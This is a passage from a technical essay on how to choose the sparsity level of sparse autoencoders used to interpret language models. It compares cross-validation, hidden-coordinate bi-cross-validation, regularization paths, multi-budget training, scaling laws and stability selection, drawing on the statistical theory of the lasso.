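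The curve is often nearly flat around its lowest point, so the exact location of the minimum is a matter of chance. The one-standard-error rule therefore chooses the largest penalty whose average error is within one standard error of the minimum. The standard error is the standard deviation of the K groups' errors divided by √K. Suppose the lowest average error is 1.00, at λ = 0.1, and the errors of the five groups have a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard error is about 0.05, so the rule allows an average error of up to about 1.05. If λ = 0.2 gives an error of 1.03 and λ = 0.4 gives 1.08, the rule picks 0.2. Statisticians first used the rule to choose the size of decision trees, and glmnet, a standard software package for the lasso, reports both the penalty the rule picks and the one with the lowest error.

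The standard error is only a rough estimate because any two of the five fits share most of their data, so the groups' errors are not independent. In the simulations of *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021), the estimate was sometimes 50 to 100% too high or too low. The rule still tended to select variables more accurately than choosing the penalty with the lowest error did, though it often predicted worse. When all pairs of predictors were equally correlated, the two methods selected variables about equally well.

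### Good predictions, too many variables

Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016) proved in *On Cross-Validated Lasso* that cross-validation comes close to the best possible predictions. If s of the p variables have nonzero coefficients and the noise is Gaussian, the prediction error shrinks with the number of observations n at the rate

√(s log p / n) × √(log(pn))

The first factor is the best rate that any method can guarantee. The second is how much looser the proven bound becomes when cross-validation chooses the penalty, which is about 3.5 times for 400 observations of 400 variables. The result allows more variables than observations, but it assumes that no predictor is close to a combination of the others. *Prediction Error of Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chatterjee and Jafarov, 2015) assumes almost nothing about the predictors, which would suit a dictionary with many similar directions.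 But its guarantee is weaker and covers only a variant of two-fold cross-validation.

Neither result guarantees that the lasso picks the right variables. In one simulation, Chetverikov and colleagues used 100 observations of 40 variables, only four of which had nonzero coefficients. The cross-validated lasso predicted almost as well as the lasso with the best penalty, but it usually selected between 5 and 30 variables. They also prove an upper limit on how many variables it selects, but with 400 observations of 400 variables, this limit is higher than the total number of variables.

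Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) explain the extra variables in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*. Suppose d predictors are at right angles and only the first matters, with a true coefficient β > 0. Ordinary regression estimates the first coefficient as β + δ₁ and the others as δ₂, …, δ_d, where the δs are independent noise of the same typical size. The lasso moves every estimate towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. It removes all the false variables only if λ/2 is at least as large as the largest of |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|. But the best predictions come from shrinking the first estimate by exactly δ₁, which brings it back to β.

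Both can happen only if δ₁ is positive and is the largest of the d noise terms in absolute value. This has probability 1/(2d), or 5% with ten variables. More data doesn't help, because all the noise terms shrink together. In their simulations with correlated and uncorrelated predictors, the lasso with the best-predicting penalty found the right variables in 9 to 27% of datasets. It did no better with 4,000 observations than with 40.

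The problem can get worse as the number of variables grows. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) consider variables that are all independent except for one correlated pair, and use the Lasso to look for the partner of one member of that pair. They prove that, with the penalty that predicts best, the probability of selecting the wrong set tends to 1 as the number of observations and variables increases. With a larger penalty, the Lasso can find the right set if the irrelevant variables are not too closely related to the relevant ones.

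These results depend on the lasso's shrinkage, so they apply most directly to SAEs with an L1 penalty. For regression that penalizes the number of variables, Meinshausen and Bühlmann cite a proof that cross-validation can find the right set of variables, under conditions on the size of the validation set. Using cross-validation on SAEs has a more basic problem, which affects all designs.

### What held-out tokens test

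*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checking SAEs on held-out tokens among common practices. The check shows whether directions learned from one set of tokens can describe another. This is useful when the dictionary is large and the data are scarce, as in the study by An and colleagues, because an SAE that had partly memorized its training tokens would do worse on new ones.

Cross-validation is a poor test of how many latents should be active on each token, because the activation vector is both input and target. The encoder reads all of a held-out vector before the decoder reconstructs it. Suppose the dictionary is fixed and a solver finds the best code with at most k latents. Raising k by one can't increase the error on any token, training or held-out, because the solver can leave the extra latent at zero. If the vector contains noise, the extra latent will fit some of it, and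 the error will fall.

Real SAEs have imperfect encoders and learn a new dictionary at each setting, so their error could occasionally rise with L0. But two published sweeps show the usual pattern, in which error falls as L0 rises, and neither has its lowest error at an intermediate L0. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs on a validation set. Reducing k from 16 to 8 hurt reconstruction, while raising it to 32 improved reconstruction slightly. The researchers chose 16 because they judged that gain too small to justify the extra active latents. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) sweeps over L1 penalties and also finds that error increases as the SAEs get sparser.

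A high score on held-out data also doesn't show that the penalty was well chosen. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 8,192 latents and an L1 penalty, and it explains 99.78% of the variance in activations from test images. The dictionary clearly works on new images, but an SAE with twice as many active latents, or perhaps half as many, might have scored nearly the same.

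The one-standard-error rule doesn't solve this problem. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of tokens, so with a million independent held-out tokens it is a thousandth of the standard deviation for one token. That margin is so small that the rule would choose an SAE almost as dense as the least sparse one. With fewer held-out tokens it would choose a sparser SAE, so the choice would depend on how much data the trainer held out.

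New tokens also have the same correlations between features as the training tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too low, mixed dictionaries reconstruct better than the true one. They would therefore also reconstruct better on held-out data.

### Hiding coordinates

The comparison with the lasso suggests a better test, which is to hide some coordinates of the activation vector, infer the code from the others, and use the code to predict the hidden ones. Cross-validation for the lasso leaves out some of the observations in a regression. In the regression for a single token, the observations are the coordinates of the activation vector, so leaving out a token leaves out the whole regression.

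Statisticians developed this idea for methods that approximate a data matrix with a small number of components, such as the singular value decomposition (SVD). More components always fit the matrix better, just as more latents do. In 1978, Svante Wold proposed leaving out scattered entries of the matrix and predicting them from the rest. Owen and Perry (2009) developed a version that leaves out whole blocks, in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*. With tokens as rows and coordinates as columns, the blocks are:

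| | Hidden coordinates | Visible coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tokens | A | B |
| Training tokens | C | D |

The method fits k components to D alone. It uses C to work out how those components extend to the hidden coordinates and B to work out how strongly each component is present in the held-out tokens. Together these give a prediction of A, which the fit has never used. For the SVD, the prediction is

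Â = B D̂⁺ C

where D̂ is the best approximation to D with k components and D̂⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. If the whole matrix has exactly k components and all of them are present in D, the prediction is perfect.

The result depends on how the data are left out. An older method fits one SVD without the row of the hidden entry and another without its column, then combines them. Its error typically keeps falling as components are added. Owen and Perry tested both methods on noisy matrices with 50 rows, 40 columns and 10 equally strong components. The older method consistently chose about 20 components, the most it could, while bi-cross-validation with single entries hidden chose slightly more than the best number. On gene activity in human kidneys, the ordinary error kept falling up to 60 components, the most they tried. The bi-cross-validated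 error fell quickly, flattened out, and was lowest at 41.

The procedure can be simpler for an SAE. Training on complete vectors gives decoder directions that cover the visible and hidden coordinates, so C and D don't need separate steps. The tester then takes new tokens, hides some coordinates, solves for each code from the visible ones, and scores the predictions for the hidden ones. The same trained SAE can be tested with many choices of hidden coordinates, but each candidate L0 still needs its own training run.

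### An example with three coordinates

Suppose an activation vector is x = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0), and the dictionary contains u = (1, 1, 1)/√3 and the unit vectors along each coordinate, e1, e2 and e3. Then x is plausibly √3u = (1, 1, 1) plus some noise.

With the full vector visible, the best fit using u alone is (1, 1, 1), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Adding e1 lets the code match the first coordinate exactly. Then u only has to fit the other two, and its best value is their average, 0.95. The error falls to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so two latents fit the full vector better than one.

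If we hide the third coordinate, the best fit to 1.1 and 0.9 using u alone is 1.0, which is the hidden value. When we add e1, it accounts for the remaining error in the first coordinate, so u can match the second coordinate exactly. The code then fits both visible coordinates perfectly but predicts 0.9 for the third.

| Code | Squared error on the full vector | Prediction for coordinate 3 | Squared error on coordinate 3 |
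|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0 |
| u and e1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The preference reverses because e1 helps only with the coordinate it was fitted to. It contributes nothing to the prediction for the third coordinate and makes the estimate of u worse. Without e1, the estimate of u averages two noisy coordinates, so their errors partly cancel. Once e1 fits the first coordinate, the estimate of u depends entirely on the second coordinate and its noise.

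The same thing happens with longer vectors. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent with variance σ², and the code uses k latents, fixed in advance, that include all the features really present. The expected squared error per coordinate is then

- σ²(1 − k/d) when the code is fitted to all d coordinates and scored on them
- about σ²(1 + k/v) when the code is fitted to v visible coordinates and scored on a hidden one.

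An unnecessary latent lowers the first error and raises the second. With 2,000 visible coordinates, the increase is only 0.05% of σ², so the test needs many tokens to detect it. The increase is larger if the solver picked the latent from a large dictionary because it happened to match the noise.

The result from a single vector can also be misleading. If we hide each coordinate of x in turn, the total squared error is 0.045 for u alone and 0.0425 for u with e1. The pair has a slightly lower error because it happens to predict the second coordinate better. Averaged over many vectors made of u plus independent noise, u alone has the lower total, 4.5σ² against 5.5σ².

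### Obstacles for SAEs

No published study seems to have used hidden coordinates to choose an SAE's sparsity. One practical difficulty is that the encoder needs a complete vector. Replacing the hidden coordinates with their averages would weaken the signal for most latents and push some below their thresholds. In a TopK SAE, it could also change which latents are selected, because whether each one is selected depends on all the others (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

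The tester would therefore have to bypass the encoder and solve for each code using only the visible part of the dictionary. Solving with an L1 penalty would work, but it would bring back shrinkage and the lasso's tendency to select too many variables. Matching pursuit is a better fit for SAEs that set k directly. It picks the latent that best matches the visible coordinates, subtracts its contribution, and repeats until it has k latents. The related orthogonal matching pursuit re-estimates all the chosen latents after each pick. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses that kind of solver to describe image embeddings with a few concepts, but it applies the solver to complete vectors.

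Solving for the codes tests the dictionary without its encoder, so the best k for a solver may be wrong for the SAE in use. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with one-pass encoders to one that uses matching pursuit. At k = 10, the matching pursuit SAE kept improving as its dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The difference may be largest in wide dictionaries with many similar directions, where one-pass encoders are worst at choosing between latents.

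A more serious problem is that real activation coordinates are correlated. The formula for hidden coordinates assumes that whatever the true features don't explain is independent noise. In a language model, much of it is probably structure that spans many coordinates, such as weak features or the dense component in Ma and colleagues' theory. A latent that fits some of this structure in the visible coordinates will also help predict the hidden ones, so the error could keep falling as L0 rises well past any useful value. The extra latents may be justified if the structure consists of weak features, but if it is dense, the test would keep favoring more latents for something that no sparse code describes well.

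A single direction with very high variance could also dominate the score. For SAEs that reconstruct two activation vectors at once, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excludes the direction of greatest variance from one of its reconstruction scores. A test with hidden coordinates may need the same correction.

The choice of which coordinates to hide also matters. In the example, if the first coordinate is hidden, the visible coordinates can't show whether e1 is active. Owen and Perry describe the same problem for components confined to a few rows or columns, and suggest randomly rotating both the matrix's rows and its columns to spread them out. With an SAE, only the coordinates should be rotated, because rotating the tokens would mix them and the codes would no longer be sparse. Applying the same rotation to the decoder leaves the codes and the total error unchanged.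 But the rotation doesn't remove the correlations.

The trainer would also have to decide how many coordinates to hide. Owen and Perry found that hiding small blocks tends to give too many components and hiding large ones too few. Leaving out half the rows and half the columns worked best in their larger simulations, where it selected the number of components that predicted best in all 60 datasets. Hiding half the coordinates may be too much for an SAE. In Gemma 2 2B, it would raise the typical cosine similarity between two random directions from about 0.02 to about 0.03. This would make similar latents harder to tell apart, and the test might select a lower L0 than the full vector can support.

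Even a perfect version of the test would choose the L0 that predicts best, which may not be the true one. In one of Owen and Perry's simulations, the matrices had 1,000 rows, 1,000 columns and 50 equally strong components, and the noise had ten times the total variance of the signal. The most accurate estimate of the signal used no components, because each was too weak to estimate well. Of the six methods compared, hiding 200 by 200 blocks came closest to the true number of components, with an average of 42.6, but had the worst prediction error. An SAE tuned on hidden coordinates could likewise leave out real features that are too weak to estimate well.

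The test is also likely to miss mixing between correlated features. If two features usually occur together, a latent that blends them predicts hidden coordinates well, because the correlation is a real property of the data. Labelled tasks are a better check for mixing, since their labels aren't used to train the SAE. Predicting hidden coordinates is better suited to detecting an L0 that is too high, which reconstructing complete vectors can't do.

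Testing this on synthetic data would take little compute. A researcher could add independent noise to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature data, train SAEs at several values of L0, and see whether the hidden-coordinate error is lowest near the true L0 of 11. The noise is essential because spare latents don't necessarily increase the error without it. Repeating the test with correlated noise, which is closer to the conditions in a language model, would show whether the minimum is still there.

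## Can one run replace a sweep over penalties?

Comparing SAEs at ten sparsity levels usually requires training ten SAEs. For the lasso, by contrast, software can compute the solutions at every penalty, called the regularization path, with about as much computation as one ordinary regression. Researchers have trained single SAEs that work at many sparsity levels, but all the levels share one dictionary, and the best dictionary for one level may not suit another.

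### How the lasso gets every solution at once

The path starts at the largest useful penalty, above which every coefficient is zero. With the loss ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|β_j|, moving coefficient j away from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of at most 2|x_j·y| and costs λ. No coefficient is worth using if λ is above

λ_max = 2 max_j |x_j·y|

As λ falls below this value, the predictor most correlated with the response enters first. The coefficients then change linearly with λ until another predictor enters or one drops out. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004) explains that this happens because the squared error is quadratic and the penalty is piecewise linear. While the same predictors are active, the best coefficients solve a set of linear equations in which λ appears only in the constant term, so they are linear in λ. The whole path can therefore be drawn from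 the coefficients at the values of λ where a predictor enters or drops out.

For example, suppose an activation vector is x = 3a + b, where a and b are decoder directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The path has three corners:

| λ | Value of a's latent | Value of b's latent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | a enters |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | b enters |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | exact reconstruction |

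Any other solution lies on a line between two corners. At λ = 5, halfway between the first two, the values are 1 and 0.

Efron, Hastie and colleagues (2004), in *Least Angle Regression*, turned this into an algorithm called LARS:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero and find the predictor most correlated with the response.
2. Increase its coefficient until a second predictor is equally correlated with the residual, the part of the response still unexplained.
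3. Change both coefficients so that the two correlations stay equal as they shrink, until a third predictor catches up.
4. Continue until every predictor has entered.

In the example, a's latent rises to 2, which leaves a residual of a + b. Both directions are equally correlated with that residual, so b enters. To match the lasso exactly, the algorithm also has to remove any predictor whose coefficient returns to zero. Efron and colleagues used data on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. LARS added all ten predictors in ten steps, starting with body mass index, while an older method that builds coefficients in tiny increments took 6,000 steps.

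The glmnet package uses a grid of penalties instead of finding the corners. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) explains that it typically solves for 100 penalties between λ_max and a thousandth of λ_max, each about 7% smaller than the one before. It adjusts one coefficient at a time and starts each penalty from the solution to the previous one, which is called a warm start. Each step takes little computation because most coefficients are zero and stay zero. On a dataset of 72 leukaemia samples and 3,571 genes, computing the whole path took less than a second. Friedman and colleagues found that in some cases, computing the path down to a small penalty was faster than solving for that penalty alone. *Autotune* (2025), a paper on tuning the lasso, still describes this approach as standard practice.

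Warm starts are safe here because the lasso's loss is convex. Any local minimum is also global, so the starting point affects how long the solver takes but not where it ends up. *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path* (2012) shows that, under mild conditions, the solution path is unique and continuous. The predictors are also fixed, so each coefficient refers to the same variable at every penalty.

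### False variables enter early

A path would be most useful if all the real variables entered before the false ones, because the analyst would then only have to find where the false ones begin. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) show in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that false variables often enter before some of the real ones, even with independent predictors and strong effects.

In their main simulation, 200 of 1,000 variables had a coefficient of 4 and the rest had zero, with 1,010 observations and noise of standard deviation 1. This is an easy problem, because ranking the variables by the size of their ordinary regression coefficients puts the 200 real ones first almost every time. On the lasso path, however, an average of only 32 real variables entered before the first false one. Over 100 repetitions, between 22 and 54 false variables had entered by the time the last real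 one did.

The cause is shrinkage. When a real variable has entered but its coefficient is still too small, part of its effect remains in the residual. With 200 such variables, the leftover effects together behave like noise, and a false variable can match them by chance. This happens even if the data contain no noise. Su and colleagues prove that, when a fixed share of the variables is real, no point on the path has very low rates of both false and missed variables. A penalty on the number of variables doesn't have this problem.

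For an SAE with a fixed dictionary and an L1 penalty, the predictors are the decoder directions, so the result suggests that no λ will select exactly the right latents on a token with many active features. The trade-off gets worse with more candidate predictors per observation and eases when a smaller share of them are real. SAEs have very many candidates and a very small share of them are active, so the size of the effect is hard to predict from these simulations. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs avoid this cause of error.

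### Why an SAE has no single path

Once a dictionary is trained and fixed, each token has a lasso path like the one in the example. But a trainer who changes the penalty also wants a new dictionary, and the loss is not convex when the dictionary can change. Swapping the positions of two latents in a good SAE, for example, gives a different SAE with the same loss. If the loss were convex, an SAE halfway between the two would be at least as good, but its two latents would both point along the average of the original directions.

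A warm start can therefore change the result as well as the speed. The same problem arises in factor analysis, which also learns directions from data. *Sparse and Simple Structure Estimation via Prenet Penalization* adds a sparsity penalty to factor analysis. At the largest penalty, its algorithm doesn't always reach the best solution, so it has to run from many starting points. The paper considers both raising and lowering the penalty step by step, and favors starting from the largest, partly because that order also works when there are more variables than observations.

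For SAEs, the evidence favors starting with a high L0 and lowering it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried both directions on their 50-feature data, where the true L0 is 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs for 30,000 steps, moving L0 steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 and holding it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 recovered the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong directions at the end.

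They suggest that the mixed directions learned at a low L0 are a local minimum that the SAE can't fully escape when L0 rises, and that too high an L0 is less likely to cause this. The low starting point was proportionally further from the true value, since 2 is less than a fifth of it and 20 is less than double it. An SAE that started at 8, or that had longer to recover, might have done better. But the result fits the theorem that too low an L0 pushes training away from the correct dictionary.

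A warm-started SAE path should therefore run from dense to sparse, the reverse of the lasso's usual order. Lasso solvers start sparse to save time, and *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization for Sparse Learning* (2014) adds that doing so also helps the solver avoid selecting irrelevant variables, including under some non-convex penalties. The predictors in those problems are fixed, so starting sparse can't corrupt them.

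A trainer following such a path would start with L0 well above any plausible value, lower it in stages, let training settle at each stage, and save a copy. Successive copies would have mostly the same latents in the same positions, so the trainer could follow one latent from stage to stage, which is difficult with separate runs. Copies saved after L0 drops below the right value would contain mixing, and the trainer would have to go back to an earlier copy instead of raising L0 again. The copies would also share any mistake made early in the run.

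Some training recipes already include a short version of this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* phased in the penalty over 5% of training for its L1 baselines on GPT-4, so those SAEs began dense. It did this to prevent dead latents, which never fire, rather than to improve the directions.

### One dictionary for many budgets

Training an SAE once and changing the number of active latents afterwards takes less compute than a sweep, but it works poorly for an ordinary TopK SAE. When *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* raised k after training, the reconstruction error improved slightly and then became much worse. The added latents, such as the 200th strongest, had not been used in reconstructions during training, so they had not been trained to reduce the error.

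Training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only its strongest latents sometimes reconstructs better than training with a stronger penalty that gives the same L0. A likely reason is that the weaker penalty shrinks activations less.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*, train for every budget at once. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, reconstructs each activation vector using its strongest latent, then its two strongest, and so on up to K. The loss is the average error:

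L = (1/K) Σ_{j=1}^{K} ‖x − x̂_j‖²

where x̂_j is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents. Take four decoder directions at right angles, with strengths 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 in some activation vector. One latent leaves an error of 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, two leave 1.25, three leave 0.25, and four leave none. The loss is the average of these, about 1.69. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 4 would have a loss of zero.

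Computing all K reconstructions takes little extra work, because each one is the previous one plus a single latent's contribution. The method runs the encoder once, sorts the K strongest latents, multiplies each latent's decoder direction by its value, and keeps a running total that gives x̂₁, x̂₂ and so on. For K = 128, this takes 128 vector additions, compared with 8,256 if each reconstruction were computed from scratch. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK in the same optimized code, and peak memory was the same.

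Computing the loss only at budgets of 1, 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 128 latents gave results indistinguishable from using every budget from 1 to 128. Using only 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction with fewer than 128 latents much worse.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and a billion tokens of web text. They compared one HierarchicalTopK SAE, trained with K = 128, with separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 32, 64 and 128, and with several JumpReLU SAEs. The single SAE explained at least as much variance as the separate ones at each of these levels, and sometimes more. Its advantage ended above 128 active latents, while BatchTopK SAEs kept improving up to about 512.

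The HierarchicalTopK SAE could beat a TopK SAE at the k the TopK SAE was trained for, which is odd because the TopK SAE could have learned the same weights and achieved the same loss. In those cases, the TopK SAE can't have reached its best solution. The extra budgets may make training easier, or the baselines may have needed more than a billion tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had earlier tried a simpler version called Multi-TopK, which adds the losses for two budgets, with the larger one given an eighth of the weight:

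L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, for example, the second budget is 128. This was enough to make reconstruction improve steadily with the number of latents at every level tested. The SAE did slightly worse at k than an ordinary TopK SAE, as one would expect when a single dictionary has to serve both budgets.

Matryoshka SAEs vary the width of the dictionary instead of the number of active latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the general goal as having the first G latents in the dictionary reconstruct well by themselves, for any number G. A small sub-dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE always consists of the same latents, whereas a budget of 32 in HierarchicalTopK can use any 32 latents in the dictionary, and these differ from token to token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that larger SAEs often do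 worse on practical tasks despite reconstructing better, so people have to train and test several sizes. A nested dictionary could replace that sweep over widths, but the trainer still has to choose how many latents are active.

### A path or a compromise?

On a true regularization path, each penalty has its own best solution. HierarchicalTopK gives each budget its own code but uses one dictionary for all of them. This can worsen reconstruction at some budgets because the best dictionary can change with L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the dictionary that reconstructs best at an L0 of 5 is very different from the one that reconstructs best at 11.

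Training on low budgets could hurt results even at the high ones. Mixing lowers the loss at budgets below the true L0, and a little mixing barely raises it at higher budgets, so some mixing lowers the average loss. Raising K above the true L0 would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the low budgets would still be part of the loss. They also tend to have the largest errors. In the example with four directions, the first budget contributes 78% of the total error.

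Every budget in the Gemma experiment may have been too small. The largest was 128, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results for a middle layer of this model suggest an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

Balagansky and colleagues have some evidence that their latents are good. They had a language model describe latents and scored how well the descriptions predicted where each latent fires. HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, while the separately trained SAEs scored worse at 128. Fewer of HierarchicalTopK's latents almost stopped firing when the budget was reduced. But the dictionary is the same at both settings, so similar scores could mean that its directions mix features equally at both. Testing for mixing would require data with known features or labelled concepts. The comparison also doesn't show whether training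 from another random start would produce the same latents.

Multi-TopK looks safer in this respect because its extra budget is larger than k. If k is already close to the right L0, the larger budget does little to encourage feature mixing. For example, a version of HierarchicalTopK that averaged over budgets from 150 to 400 would avoid the most harmful terms while still giving a range of candidates. Choosing that range would require a rough idea of the right L0.

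### When many penalties give the same L0

A sweep might also reveal the right L0 directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on their 50-feature data with different values of λ. L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ, rather than falling steadily as λ rose.

This may be because a JumpReLU latent remains active if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Suppose every real feature has a strength of 1, and a spare latent can reduce the error by only 0.01. Then any λ between 0.01 and 1, a hundredfold range, keeps exactly the real features. A trainer who saw such a plateau could choose an SAE from the middle of it without labels or known features.

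The plateau depends on a clear gap between real features and everything else. The synthetic data contain no noise, so the gap is wide. In a language model, feature strengths probably range from strong to barely detectable, and L0 might then fall smoothly as λ rises. With strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, for instance, L0 changes at λ = 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, and no single plateau stands out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have not shown a plateau in a language model. Their JumpReLU SAEs performed well at high L0 on Gemma 2 2B, but this is indirect evidence at best. Plotting L0 against λ for the same layer would test for a plateau more directly.

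Even a plateau in such a plot could come from the training method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with ProLU, an activation function that also uses thresholds. With one gradient estimator, L0 stayed below 25 across a fortyfold range of penalties. This doesn't show that the model has fewer than 25 active features per token, because other SAEs on the same layer used many more latents and reconstructed better. A plateau would be more convincing if it appeared at the same L0 with different SAE designs and gradient estimators.

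### What a sweep costs, and what small runs can predict

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso swept L0 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. At each L0, they trained three SAEs from different random starts, each on 500 million tokens. Testing ten values of L0 this way takes 30 runs and 15 billion tokens per layer. They considered that too much compute to repeat for every layer.

Tuning λ takes more compute because the learning rate often needs tuning with it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a grid of five penalties, four learning rates and two schedules for reviving dead latents for its ReLU baselines. Each run processed about 51 billion tokens, so all 40 combinations would take about 2 trillion. Running the language model once and feeding its activations to several SAEs saves some compute, but each SAE still has to be trained.

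Wide SAEs take the most computation to sweep. On GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6. Since the work per token also grows with width, an SAE ten times as wide needs about four times the tokens and 40 times the computation. Running the sweep on small SAEs and extrapolating to wide ones would take less computation.

The same paper fitted a formula for doing this to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4. It predicts the reconstruction error at convergence, as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation, from the width n and the number of active latents k:

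L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second is the error that remains however wide it gets, and it falls slowly as k rises. Because γ is negative, extra width helps more when k is larger. Putting some typical settings into the formula gives:

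| k | Error with 16,384 latents | Error with 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

A trainer with a target error could use such a table to find the k that reaches it at a given width, without training the wide SAEs first. For example, 131,072 latents with k = 32 give about the same error as 16,384 latents with k = 128. The fitted values apply only to GPT-4, and larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error, so anyone studying another model would have to refit the formula from a few small runs. The formula also holds only when k is small compared with the number of coordinates.

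In the wider SAE, the predicted error falls by about 10% each time k doubles, with no bend or minimum to indicate a good value of k. The trainer also can't find the best L0 on a small SAE and reuse it on a large one, because the best L0 depends on width.

Dense-to-sparse training, shared dictionaries and scaling laws can all reduce the compute needed to produce candidate SAEs, but the trainer still needs a rule for choosing one. Lasso users normally choose by cross-validation after computing the full path of solutions. Cross-validation on held-out tokens would nearly always pick the densest SAE.

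## Can stability selection choose the penalty?

Stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in most runs. Researchers have run a similar check on SAEs by training several from different random starts and counting the latents they share. This identifies latents that depend on the random start, but is a poor way to choose L0 because TopK SAEs agree more when they are sparser, and SAEs that are too sparse can all learn the same wrong directions.

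### How it works for the lasso

A cross-validated lasso usually selects too many variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, filter out the false ones in five steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to that half over a range of penalties, and record which variables it selects at each one.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. For each variable and penalty, compute the share of the halves in which the lasso selected the variable.
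5. Keep every variable whose share reaches a threshold π at any penalty in the range.

They tried this on 115 samples of bacteria, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how fast the bacteria make vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes had no real relationship to vitamin production. The cross-validated lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. In stability selection, the four top-ranked genes were all unshuffled. A version that also randomly varies each gene's penalty ranked all six unshuffled genes first.

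The method comes with an upper limit on V, the number of false variables it keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidate variables, and q is the average number that the lasso selects from half of the data at one or more penalties in the range. With 1,000 candidates, a threshold of 0.9 and a q of 28, the limit is 784/800, or just under one false variable.

To derive the formula, suppose the lasso selects each false variable with a probability of at most q/p. Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so the lasso selects a given false variable in both with a probability of at most (q/p)². A variable selected in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs, or a fraction 2π − 1 for a threshold of π. The chance that a fraction reaches some level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so the chance that a given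 false variable reaches the threshold is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over at most p false variables gives the formula. The analyst can't use larger subsamples and keep the same guarantee, because any two of them would share observations.

The q/p in the first step depends on two assumptions. The lasso must do no worse than random guessing, and it must be equally likely to select any of the false variables. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2018) explains that, in practice, the false variables should all be about equally correlated with the real ones. A false variable that closely tracks a real one breaks the second assumption.

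With stability selection, an analyst chooses an error rate instead of a penalty. An analyst who sets the threshold π to 0.9 and accepts one false variable can work out q from the formula, then run the lasso from its largest penalty downwards until q variables have entered. This doesn't require knowing the noise level, which the right lasso penalty normally depends on. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results. But q has to be at least as large as the number of real variables, or the method will miss some of them.

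Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. They draw complementary pairs, each made of a random half of the data and the remaining half, and their limit holds even with a single pair. In exchange, the limit applies to variables that the original procedure seldom selects, instead of to false variables. For example, if the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 variables and π is 0.6, then among variables with a below-average chance of selection, their method keeps on average at most a quarter as many as the lasso would. This describes more accurately what resampling can do, because if the lasso selects a false variable nearly every time, resampling will confirm it.

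### Choosing the penalty by a limit on instability

Stability can also set the penalty directly. Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, do this for networks of variables, such as genes, where a penalty controls how many pairs the method connects. They fit the network to many subsamples at each penalty. If a connection appears in a share θ of the subsamples, two of the fitted networks disagree about it with probability

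2θ(1 − θ)

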